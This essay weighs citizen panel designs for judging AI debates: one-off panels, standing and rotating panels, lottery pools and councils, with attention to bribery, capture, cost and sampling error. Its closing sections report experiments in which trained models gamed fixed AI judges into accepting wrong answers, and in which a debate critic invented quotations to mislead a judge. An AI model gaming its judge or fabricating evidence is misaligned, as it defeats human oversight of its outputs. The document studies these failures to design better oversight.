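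The comparison has two weaknesses. The fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Each firm also switched among only three officials, without knowing it, so partners sometimes met again. The experiment leaves out the costs of rotation, such as training new staff.

Later experiments support the main finding but differ on whose behaviour changed. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to returning favours. Rotation did not reduce the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned favours less often when partners changed. German firms also offered fewer and smaller bribes.

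A pool from which judges are drawn by lot for each case is the panel design closest to the changing partners in Abbink's experiment. On a panel that replaces a third of its members every six months, a lobbyist could deal with the same judge for 18 months, much like one of the experiment's fixed pairs.

Drawing judges by lottery from a large pool makes bribery less effective. Suppose a panel has twelve judges, each unbribed judge is equally likely to vote either way, and a coin decides ties. An interest group that has bribed three judges on a fixed panel wins about 83% of its debates. If a lottery instead draws twelve judges for each debate from a pool of 300 that includes those three, the group wins about 51%. It would have to bribe 75 people in the pool to average three per panel, and any of them might report it.

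Rotation does less to prevent a single large bribe. Abbink points out that cities have bribed members of the International Olympic Committee to win the Games, although the two sides would not deal with each other again. A verdict that sets a rule for millions of chatbot users might also be worth a large bribe. Organisers could protect such a debate by drawing its judges on the day, so that nobody knows in advance whom to bribe.

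Gastil and Wright would also use secret ballots, since a briber who can't see how a member voted can't tell whether the bribe worked. Owen and Smith object that secret votes make members less accountable to one another and to the public. For AI debates, secrecy seems the better choice, because a judge has no voters to answer to and the developer doesn't need names to use the votes. Organisers still need to link each judge's votes over time to detect drift, so someone has to keep a record of who cast which votes, preferably someone the developer doesn't employ.

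### When a few members lead the rest

One member can also gain outsized influence over a panel without bribery. Suppose three newcomers on a panel of twelve always copy one experienced judge, and each of the other eight is equally likely to vote either way. If a coin toss decides ties, the experienced judge's side wins about 91% of the time, compared with 61% if nobody copied anyone. A lobbyist could then usually win the panel's vote by persuading only that judge.

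Rotating panels make this possible because they deliberately put newcomers beside experienced members. Fixed panels have no newcomers, but leaders can still emerge and keep their position for the whole term. A confident speaker can also dominate a one-off panel for a day, although outsiders have little time to find out who that is.

It is unclear how often experienced members lead the others. In the Kentucky jury study, having an experienced foreperson did not predict the verdict. Panels can reduce the risk by having members record a first vote before any discussion. Organisers could then also measure it by checking whether newcomers usually switch their votes towards those of the longest-serving judges.

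Owen and Smith would rely on trained facilitators to stop skilled members from dominating, which leaves the panel more dependent on its staff.

### Whether rotation gives power to the staff

Rotating citizens can come to depend on permanent staff, as they did on the secretary in Ostbelgien. A long-serving judge might at least notice if the instructions changed or a certain kind of question stopped appearing.

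Evidence from legislatures is less worrying. According to Gastil and Wright, many scholars of American legislatures worry less that staff have hidden power than that staff struggle to get legislators' attention. Legislators and staff take time to build trust, and turnover interrupts this, so new members may listen to staff less. Gastil and Wright add that legislatures of mostly lay members, such as New Hampshire's, aren't necessarily less able to do their job than professional ones such as California's.

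Legislatures with term limits would offer a closer but imperfect test. A politician who has to leave may be planning to run for another office and can ask a party for advice, while a citizen drawn by lot usually has no political career or party.

Training newcomers could increase the staff's influence. Bagg (2022) argues that any programme thorough enough to prepare citizens chosen by lot to write laws would give facilitators and political insiders many chances to manipulate them. Bagg would instead use lotteries to fight corruption, because randomly chosen citizens can judge independently. Judging a debate takes far less preparation than writing a law, so panels could reduce this risk by keeping briefings short.

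### Grand juries and the prosecutors who brief them

In American grand juries, citizens hear case after case from the same prosecutor's office. A grand jury decides whether there is enough evidence to indict someone, or formally charge them with a crime. According to Pew Research Center's *What to know about federal grand juries*, federal ones have 16 to 23 members and usually meet several times a month for months or even years. They typically hear only the prosecution's side, and at least 12 members must agree to indict.

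Federal grand juries almost always agree to indict. In the 2016 fiscal year, they indicted more than 55,000 people and refused to indict six. In 2007, the year with the most refusals in the last decade of official figures, they refused 23 times while federal authorities began 68,413 criminal cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Track Failed Indictments as DOJ Falls Under Scrutiny* (2026).

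*Appointed but (Nearly) Prevented from Serving* (Crocker, 2004) explains why jurors depend on the prosecutor. Jurors in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, served for four months, and prosecutors presented 50 to 70 cases a day, two days a week. That is about 2,000 cases in a term, with seven to ten minutes for each in an eight-hour day. Jurors could question witnesses about the facts but had to ask the prosecutor about the law.

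This is evidence against the idea that long service makes citizens independent of officials. By their last month these jurors had heard well over a thousand cases, but they still had only one source of advice on the law. Ohio had no similar one-day jury to compare them with, so nobody can say whether the long term made them more or less dependent.

Crocker was a grand jury foreperson in 2003, when a judge gave the jury unusually detailed instructions about its independence. The judge also told the jurors about complaints that people in Cleveland faced more serious charges for minor drug possession than people in the suburbs. The prosecutor asked a court to dismiss the whole jury and wanted a new judge and foreperson. After one day together, the other jurors told Crocker, "if you go down, we all go down together". The jury heard cases on only one day, the last of its term.

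Crocker, a law professor who had represented prisoners on death row, tells only one side of the story, and no court ruled on whether the prosecutor's objections were right. Still, the dispute suggests that an office used to a cooperative panel may try to replace the panel when someone encourages it to be independent. A company's staff could replace a debate panel without asking a court.

Grand juries can also become well informed and still have little say over the outcome. *Harvesting the Grand Jury's "Lay Expertise" in Officer-Involved Shootings* (Gentithes, 2025) describes how prosecutors may present evidence about a killing by police for months. Jurors come to understand what caused the shooting and what might prevent another, but prosecutors let them decide only whether to indict. Gentithes would let grand juries publish their views and recommend changes to police training. A debate panel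 has the same problem if it can only vote for one side, so judges should be able to report that a question is misleading or that neither answer is acceptable.

### Refusals to indict

Grand juries have recently become less compliant in politically sensitive cases. In Washington, three successive grand juries refused to indict a protester accused of brushing an FBI agent's arm, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). Lawfare, which covers law and national security, counted at least six failed attempts to get indictments there in 2025.

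In October 2026 a Washington grand jury refused to indict Cassidy Hutchinson, a former White House aide who had testified against President Trump. *Grand jury refuses to indict former White House aide Cassidy Hutchinson* (Durkin Richer and Tucker, 2026) relied on two unnamed people familiar with the case. Earlier that year, another Washington grand jury refused to indict Democratic lawmakers over a video urging troops to reject unlawful orders.

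Nobody has a reliable total. NACDL's *Case Tracker*, run by an association of defence lawyers, found that officials report refusals inconsistently, though some courts have begun to record them.

The refusals show that a panel can resist the office that briefs it, even when it hears only one side. They don't show whether long service helped, because none of these accounts compares new jurors with experienced ones. Reason's *The failed indictment of Cassidy Hutchinson reflects grand jury resistance* (2026) attributes the refusals to politically motivated cases with weak evidence. If that is right, earlier grand juries may have agreed with prosecutors so often because most cases were strong. Washington jurors' political views could also explain some of the refusals.

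Agreement rates are a poor measure of capture. A debate panel that always sides with the developer's staff may be under their influence, or the staff may usually be right. To find out, organisers could have two independent teams write the briefing for the same debate and give each version to half the judges. If the halves voted differently by more than chance would explain, the briefing would be influencing the verdict.

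Debate judges hear both sides, which gives them an advantage over grand jurors. Staff would mainly influence them through the wording of the question, the instructions and the choice of debates. Rotating the staff who control these would probably do more good than keeping the same judges longer, and Abbink's results suggest it would also make it harder for outsiders to buy favours.

### A company that pays for the panel

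A developer might ask citizens to judge a debate about whether its chatbot should tell people to take a break after several hours of conversation. A verdict in favour could reduce use and cost the developer money. The developer may also pay the judges, write the question, employ the staff and decide what to do with the verdict. Nobody appears to have measured how much such a sponsor can sway a citizen panel, so the risks have to be worked out from the incentives.

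Payment is a problem mainly when judges hope to be paid again. A long-serving judge may come to rely on the income and avoid verdicts that might annoy the company, even without any threat. *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy*, an online discussion of lotteries in politics, includes a similar argument that members of standing bodies develop interests ordinary citizens don't share, for example in their own pay. A single non-renewable term removes most of this pressure, whether it lasts a day or a year. If members can renew, as in Gastil and Wright's shorter version, the company should have no say in who stays.

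A company could also keep asking the same question until it gets the answer it wants. Prosecutors in the United States can do this, because a grand jury's refusal to indict does not necessarily stop them from presenting the same case to another, as the Congressional Research Service notes. If each panel has a 30% chance of giving the company's preferred verdict, the chance that at least one of three panels will do so is 66%. This is easier with one-off panels, because a new group would not know that the question had been asked before, whereas members of a standing panel would recognise it.

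To prevent this, the organisers could publish each question before any panel hears it and then publish every verdict, including any the company decides not to use. They should still be free to repeat debates to check for drift, as long as they say in advance how many panels will judge each one and how they will combine the results.

The company's greatest power may be choosing the questions, since a panel can't object to a practice it never judges. newDemocracy's *Multi-Body Sortition* summarises a plan by Terry Bouricius that separates this job from judging. An Agenda Council, drawn by lot from interested people, would serve three-year terms and decide which topics need new laws, while temporary bodies would handle other parts of the work.

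For AI debates, a similar council could choose the questions and supervise the staff while short-term judges gave the verdicts. Its members would serve long enough to learn how the staff work, but their small number and long terms would also make them the obvious people for the company to befriend. Because they would have no vote on the verdicts, the company could gain influence only over the list of questions. The council would need its whole budget in advance so that the company couldn't cut it after an unwelcome verdict.

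## Four designs compared on the same workload

Suppose a developer has 2,400 debates a year for citizens to judge, whichever design it uses. Twelve citizens judge each debate, and each takes half an hour to read it and vote. That makes 28,800 judgments and 14,400 hours of judging a year. Every new judge also gets six hours of training.

The half hour is a guess. Participants in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues took about 11 minutes, which would cut the judging to 5,280 hours. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect quick judging. It finds that a judge needs to inspect only a very small number of bits of the transcript to reach the right answer, even for complex problems. But the result covers yes-or-no questions with a right answer. On a question of values, no single line settles the matter, so judges probably have to read the whole debate.

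### Hours and people

| Design | People on the panel | Debates per seat in a year | Judging hours per seat | Training hours in a year | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off panels | 1,200 over the year | 24 | 12 | 7,200 | 21,600 |
| Standing panel with fixed members | 24 | 1,200 | 600 | 144 (first year only) | 14,544 |
| Rotating panel | 24 at a time, 16 new each year | 1,200 | 600 | 96 (after the first year) | 14,496 |
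| Pool with case lottery | 300 | 96 | 48 | 1,800 | 16,200 |

One-off judges spend one six-hour day training and two judging, in groups of twelve that see the same 24 debates. In the fixed and rotating panels, a lottery picks half of the 24 members for each debate. The rotating panel replaces eight members every six months, so each person serves for 18 months and judges about 1,800 debates.

Training takes up a third of the time in one-off panels, 11% in the pool and 1% in the small panels. Total training hours equal 172,800 divided by the number of debates each person judges. If one-off judges judged 48 debates instead of 24, training would fall to 3,600 hours, but each person would have to serve five days instead of three.

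The small panels use few hours in total but require 600 hours a year from each member, about a third of a full-time job. Many people with a job or small children would have to refuse, however well the panel paid. One-off panels need many more people. If 5% of those invited accept, which is usual for citizens' assemblies, the organisers would have to write to 24,000 people a year for one-off panels, 6,000 for the pool and 480 to fill a panel of 24. The last figure is surely too low, since a smaller share would accept such a heavy commitment.

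### A council that does not judge

*Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition* (Bouricius, 2013) argues that a single body can't have the benefits of both short and long terms, and proposes dividing lawmaking among several bodies drawn by lot. Review Panels of perhaps 150 people, with overlapping terms of about three years, would turn proposals into bills. A separate Policy Jury of at least 400 would then hear the case for and against each bill and vote on it in secret, without discussion. Most participants would serve for no more than a week.

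Bouricius also gives long-serving citizens power over the process. A Rules Council would write the procedures for the other bodies, and its members could not know which future bills their rules would help. An Oversight Council would handle complaints about biased presentations and could hire and dismiss staff. A city could adopt some bodies from the plan and leave out others.

A simpler version for AI debates has two bodies, much as Ostbelgien does. A standing council of 24 citizens would choose the questions, set the rules, supervise the staff and follow up on what the developer did with the verdicts, while one-off panels would judge the debates. If the council met for six hours a month, its meetings and training would add 1,872 hours, for a total of about 23,500, which is 61% more than the fixed panel. Drawing the judges from a pool of 300 instead would reduce the total to about 18,100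 hours.

The council should not control every rule. If members of the public can force a question onto the list by collecting signatures, Bouricius would have a separate body set the number required, because a council that chooses the agenda may be tempted to protect its position by setting the number too high.

### How far each panel could miss the public

Suppose the public is evenly split on whether AI systems should put caution ahead of helpfulness. The share of a randomly drawn panel that favors caution will usually differ from 50%, and the standard error measures the typical difference. It is about 10 percentage points for 24 people, 3 for 300 and 1.4 for 1,200. Over a full year, the rotating panel does slightly better than the fixed one, at 9.3 points, because 32 different people serve on it.

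These figures describe a whole year of verdicts. In every design, a single verdict comes from twelve people, so its standard error is about 14 points. If 60% of the public would side with caution, twelve randomly chosen judges would still vote the other way about a quarter of the time, with a coin deciding ties. One-off panels and the pool make this mistake in some debates but not others, so their errors on similar questions largely cancel over the year.

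The errors of a fixed panel don't cancel out in the same way. If 60% of the public favoured caution, about one in six 24-member panels would still lean against it, counting half of the evenly split panels as leaning against. The developer would then receive verdicts that leaned the wrong way on that question until the members' terms ended.

The standard error measures only chance variation in who is selected, not the difference between people who accept an invitation and people who refuse. If those who accept are 8 points more cautious than everyone else, a panel of 1,200 will be about 8 points off, more than five times its standard error. The standard error also leaves out members quitting, members' views changing during service, slanted briefings and biases shared by the whole public. Quotas for age, region and education reduce the error a little. Discussion can increase it, because a confident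 speaker may change several votes at once.

### The five designs compared

The table below rates the designs on five tests and labels the support for each rating. "Measured" means researchers have tested it on people judging debates. "Inferred" means it follows from a calculation or from evidence about something similar, such as surveys, juries or bribery experiments. "Assumed" means it is plausible but has no direct support.

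| Test | One-off panels | Fixed standing panel | Rotating panel | Pool with case lottery | Council plus one-off judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Beginners (measured, on facts) | Most practice (assumed) | Much practice, mixed with newcomers (assumed) | Some practice (assumed) | Beginners (measured, on facts) |
| Resemblance to the public | Best (inferred) | Poor (inferred) | Poor (inferred) | Good (inferred) | Best for verdicts, poor for choosing questions (inferred) |
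| Protection from debaters | Good (inferred) | Poor (inferred) | Poor (inferred) | Good (inferred) | Good (inferred) |
| Protection from outside interests | Good, though staff are a weak point (inferred) | Poor (inferred) | Poor (inferred) | Good (inferred) | Good for verdicts, fair for questions (assumed) |
| Ability to detect drift | Good (inferred) | None without outside judges (inferred) | Weak (inferred) | Good if members join in groups (inferred) | Good for verdicts, weak for questions (inferred) |

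Only two of the 25 ratings are measured, and both concern the same thing, the accuracy of people judging their first debate.

The strongest argument for long service is that practice may make judges more accurate, but this is also where the evidence is weakest. Even a modest gain would be valuable. If each judge is right 60% of the time on a factual question and judges make their mistakes independently, a panel of twelve is right about 75% of the time. If practice raised each judge's accuracy to 65%, the panel would be right about 85% of the time. One-off panels of beginners would need about 25 judges per debate to match that, which would raise their total time to 45,000 hours a year. A developer who cared only about getting factual questions right would have good reason to find out whether a year of practice raises accuracy by five percentage points.

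The ratings for protection from debaters depend on how much a debater can gain from each panel's quirks. That gain is more than three times as large with 24 regular judges as with a pool of 300. The one-off panels' rating assumes that training starts after the judges have finished. None of the designs protects against biases that the whole public shares.

Bribing one judge would give an outside interest a vote in 24 debates with one-off panels, 96 with the pool and 1,200 a year with the fixed panel. Bribing six of the 24 fixed members would put an average of three friendly judges on every debate that year. Three bribed members of a one-off panel could do as much damage in each debate, but only in 24 debates, 1% of the year's work.

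The small panels are bad at detecting drift because they bring in few newcomers or none. The pool can do much better if half its members are replaced every six months. It would then always have 150 newcomers and 150 members with six months' experience, enough to detect a five-point gap between the two groups in a single round of repeat debates. Members would serve only a year, so this comparison would not reveal effects that take longer to appear.

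One-off judges don't serve long enough to drift, but the council in the combined design might. Its members could gradually lose interest in questions that matter to the public, and the verdicts wouldn't show it. To detect this, the organisers could give a one-off panel the same list of suggested questions once a year and compare its choices with the council's.

### Supporting rules and their costs

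Some of these ratings depend on rules that any design can adopt.

**Secret assignment.** Only the body that runs the lottery should know who will judge a debate until the judges sit down to read it, so that lobbyists and debaters can't target them. With 2,400 debates spread over 50 weeks, a pool would need 48 judges a week, each working a six-hour day. Every member would serve eight days a year without knowing in advance which debates they would get. If one in ten failed to turn up, the organisers would have to call about 54 a week. Letting people judge from home would be easier, but the organisers couldn't tell who else was in the room.

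Courts can also punish people who tamper with juries. Owen and Smith suggest that courts rarely need measures such as isolating a jury because the option of using them deters tampering. A panel set up by a company could rely only on contracts, unless lawmakers extended jurors' protection to its members.

**Delayed release of verdicts.** The developer would receive a panel's verdicts only after its judges had left. For one-off panels the delay is a few days and matters little. For a rotating panel it would be up to 18 months, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the debaters. With a fixed panel, the developer would have to wait until the end of the panel's term. The rule is therefore easiest to apply to the panels that need it least. A pool of 300 could reasonably do without it, since debaters gain little from exploiting the average of its judges' quirks.

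A ban on successive terms gives judges less reason to please the developer, but in a small place it can exhaust the supply of volunteers. Suppose Ostbelgien had 60,000 people old enough to serve and 5% would accept an invitation. One-off panels that needed 1,200 people a year, with a lifetime ban on returning, would run out after two and a half years. A pool that needed 300 new people a year would last ten years. In a country with 50 million adults, the limit would hardly matter.

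**Calibration and repeat debates.** Adding 120 calibration debates and 120 repeat debates to the 2,400 ordinary ones would increase judging time by 10%, or 1,440 hours. Each member of the fixed panel would judge 60 calibration debates a year, so it would take two and a half years to reach the roughly 150 needed to test one person fairly. Each member of the pool would judge about five, which is only enough to track the group as a whole. One-off panels could reuse a dozen calibration debates all year, while a fixed panel would need new ones every time.

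**An outside body holds the list.** It would run the lotteries, publish how many names it drew and rejected, pay the judges and keep the only record of who cast which vote. Owen and Smith point to public bodies that already organise participation at arm's length from government, such as the Tuscany Participation Authority in Italy, France's National Commission on Public Debate and Quebec's Environmental Public Hearings Board. A developer might struggle to persuade such a body to run its panel. A university or polling company would be easier to hire, but it would want the contract renewed, so the developer should pay for several years in advance. The developer would also be unable to fix problems quickly, such as a judge who plainly isn't reading the debates.

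With a council, secret assignment, and calibration and repeat debates, the pool would take about 19,500 hours a year, not counting the outside body's staff. That is less than the 21,600 hours for one-off panels without these extras.

### When panels train an AI judge

A developer that needs far more than 2,400 verdicts can train a reward predictor on those 2,400 and use it to judge the rest. The developer then has to choose whose votes the predictor learns from and how often to update it.

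Sana and colleagues tested how the choice of raters affects an AI model. They trained one model only on the ratings of their panel of 145 people and another on the ratings of the whole pool of volunteers. They then compared the models' answers against 75 principles that a separate representative panel of Americans had written. The panel's model ranked higher under all six ranking methods. A third model, trained on everyone's ratings weighted by each person's chance of selection, ranked between the two.

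This supports giving the predictor a balanced panel, but the weighted version should have done as well as the average panel. The researchers trained on only one draw, which may have been a lucky one. Sana and colleagues note that averaging over several panels would reduce the effect of luck, and one-off panels do this averaging automatically.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a way to keep such a judge up to date. The developer builds a small model of each citizen, instead of one predictor for everybody, and these models vote on the AI system's possible answers. Each model is a list of weights on a fixed, shared set of scoring functions, such as one for care and another for respect for authority, so adding a newcomer takes only a few judgments. In a simulation with invented people from three centuries, the models ordered pairs of answers correctly 86% to 91% of the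 time after about twenty comparisons per person. One-off judges with 24 debates each would supply about that many. However, real people will not fit six weights as neatly as invented ones do, and weights on old scoring functions can't capture a value that nobody held when the developer built those functions.

Freedman would add new people every period and drop those who joined too long ago. Error then comes from imperfect models of each person, from using only a sample of people, and from outdated views. If the jury contains people from the last ω periods, the average member joined (ω − 1)/2 periods ago. If the public's values move by at most δ per period, the error from outdated views is therefore at most (ω − 1)δ/2. Keeping people longer increases this error but makes the jury larger, which reduces the sampling error.

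The table applies this to a question on which the public is almost evenly split and opinion moves two points a year in the same direction. It combines sampling and staleness errors into one typical error in percentage points, leaves out errors in the models, and counts each person once, in the year they joined.

| New people each year | Verdicts from the last year only | Last two years | Last five years |
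|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (rotating panel) | 12.5 | 8.9 | 6.9 |
| 300 (pool) | 2.9 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 1,200 (one-off panels) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.1 |

A predictor trained on a rotating panel has few people to learn from, so it does best with five years of verdicts, and even then it is less accurate than either alternative. The pool does best with about two years. The two-point shift is a guess, and a question on which opinion moves faster would need newer verdicts. Mixing people from different periods may also make the choice of voting rule matter more. In Freedman's simulation, four voting rules picked the same answer in seven of nine cases when the jurors all came from one century, but in only one of three cases when they came from all three centuries.

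Values may take years to change, but debaters can learn to fool a predictor much faster. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small language models on primary-school maths problems against fixed AI judges, in twelve model-judge pairings. Wang counted a judge as starting to fail when its rate of accepting wrong answers had risen 30% of the way from its initial level to 100%. This took between 13 and 49 training steps, or roughly 800 to 3,200 answers. By the end of training, the judges' approval had risen sharply, but the model's accuracy on new problems had risen by no more than four points in any pairing.

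Within one family of models, the smallest judge ended up accepting almost every wrong answer, while the largest moved about 40% of the way there. But judges of similar size from three different families ended up between 37% and 85% of the way there, so size alone is a poor guide to safety. Wang's models were tiny and no opponent pointed out their mistakes, so a good debate should slow the process. Even so, the experiment suggests that a developer should track how many debates a predictor has scored since its last update, as well as how many months have passed. At 64 answers per step, a predictor would score 2,400 debates in less than 38 steps.

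Fresh verdicts are useful only if they cover what the debaters do now. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the basic problem as estimating a goal from data and then optimising against the estimate. The optimisation pushes the system towards the kinds of answers with the least data. More votes on last year's debates would therefore not fix the predictor's new weaknesses.

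An early experiment supports regular updates. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a cycle in which crowdworkers rate answers from the latest version of an assistant, and the researchers retrain their preference model (a kind of reward predictor) on old and new ratings, then use it to train the next version. In a controlled test, they trained one assistant on about 44,000 older comparisons and another on the same number, a third of them from recent versions. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant. The preference model was also less accurate on answers from the latest versions (67%) than on older ones (74%). Better answers seem to be harder to tell apart, so later updates may need more votes than earlier ones.

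The panel in the example could manage four updates a year. Every three months, citizens would judge 600 debates between the current debaters, and the developer would compare their verdicts with the predictor's before retraining it on them. Each check would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement from 80% to about 73%. Sixteen checks a year of 150 debates each would catch problems sooner, but only if agreement had fallen by about 14 points. Between checks, the developer should limit how long it trains the debaters, because a predictor can fail within hours of computing time.

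Citizens should judge these debates without seeing the predictor's verdicts. AISI warns that people who audit AI systems have trouble staying attentive when almost everything they see is fine. Citizens who knew they were only checking a usually reliable predictor might start approving its verdicts automatically.

Each update should use different citizens from the last, or retraining will reinforce the same people's quirks in the predictor. One-off panels would bring in 300 new people every three months, and the pool would bring in 150 every six months. If the developer skips the updates, judge hacking will return and the predictor's estimate of public values will go out of date, however often the citizens rotate.

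Kenton and colleagues doubt that regular updates can keep pace as models become more capable. They think debate has a better chance because the strong model helps the judge by pointing out its opponent's errors. A developer can use both, but the debates have to be good. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their AI judge, the critic started inventing quotations and accusing the other side of misreading the question, and the judge often believed it. Citizens who read a sample of the debates would be more likely than the judge to notice these tactics.

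### Which design for how many debates

| Debates a year | Ordinary stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 600 | One-off panels | Large one-off juries, with an outside body or council choosing the questions |
| About 600 to 5,000 | Pool with case lottery | Council, with fresh judges for the verdicts |
| Many more | AI judge, with a pool to update and check it | Citizens decide directly, and the AI judge handles only routine debates |

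High stakes here means that a verdict will set a rule for millions of users or could cost someone a lot of money.

A 300-person pool suits only some workloads. With fewer than 600 debates a year, each member would judge fewer than 24, so the pool would need more training per debate than one-off panels do. With 5,000, each member would spend 100 hours judging 200 debates, which is probably close to the most that a broad mix of people would accept. The organisers could enlarge the pool to handle more, but 100,000 debates a year would take 600,000 hours of judging, equivalent to more than 300 full-time jobs.

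A verdict with very high stakes should have more than twelve judges. If 60% of the public favoured one side, a jury of twelve would pick the other side a quarter of the time, while a jury of 400 would almost never do so. If each jury of 400 trained for a day and judged twelve debates, each debate would take 400 hours of citizens' time, compared with nine for an ordinary one-off panel. A developer could run juries this large for perhaps a few dozen debates a year.

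The rotating panel is the best choice when judges need long training and the stakes are modest. If the debates concerned specialised medical decisions and each judge needed 60 hours of preparation, training would take 72,000 hours a year for one-off panels, 18,000 for the pool and 960 for a rotating panel. The rotating panel would not suit higher stakes because it would still be small, easy to approach and unrepresentative. Rotation also suits the council, whose members need time to learn how the staff and the developer work.

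A fixed panel makes sense mainly for a trial lasting a few weeks, when the developer wants to see how the same people react to different debate formats. Over that period it is hardly different from a one-off panel. A fixed panel could also work for low-stakes factual debates with plenty of calibration questions, if practice turns out to improve accuracy.

The council or the outside body that holds the list should also decide which debates have high stakes, because a developer could label a question that threatened its revenue as routine and send it to the AI judge.
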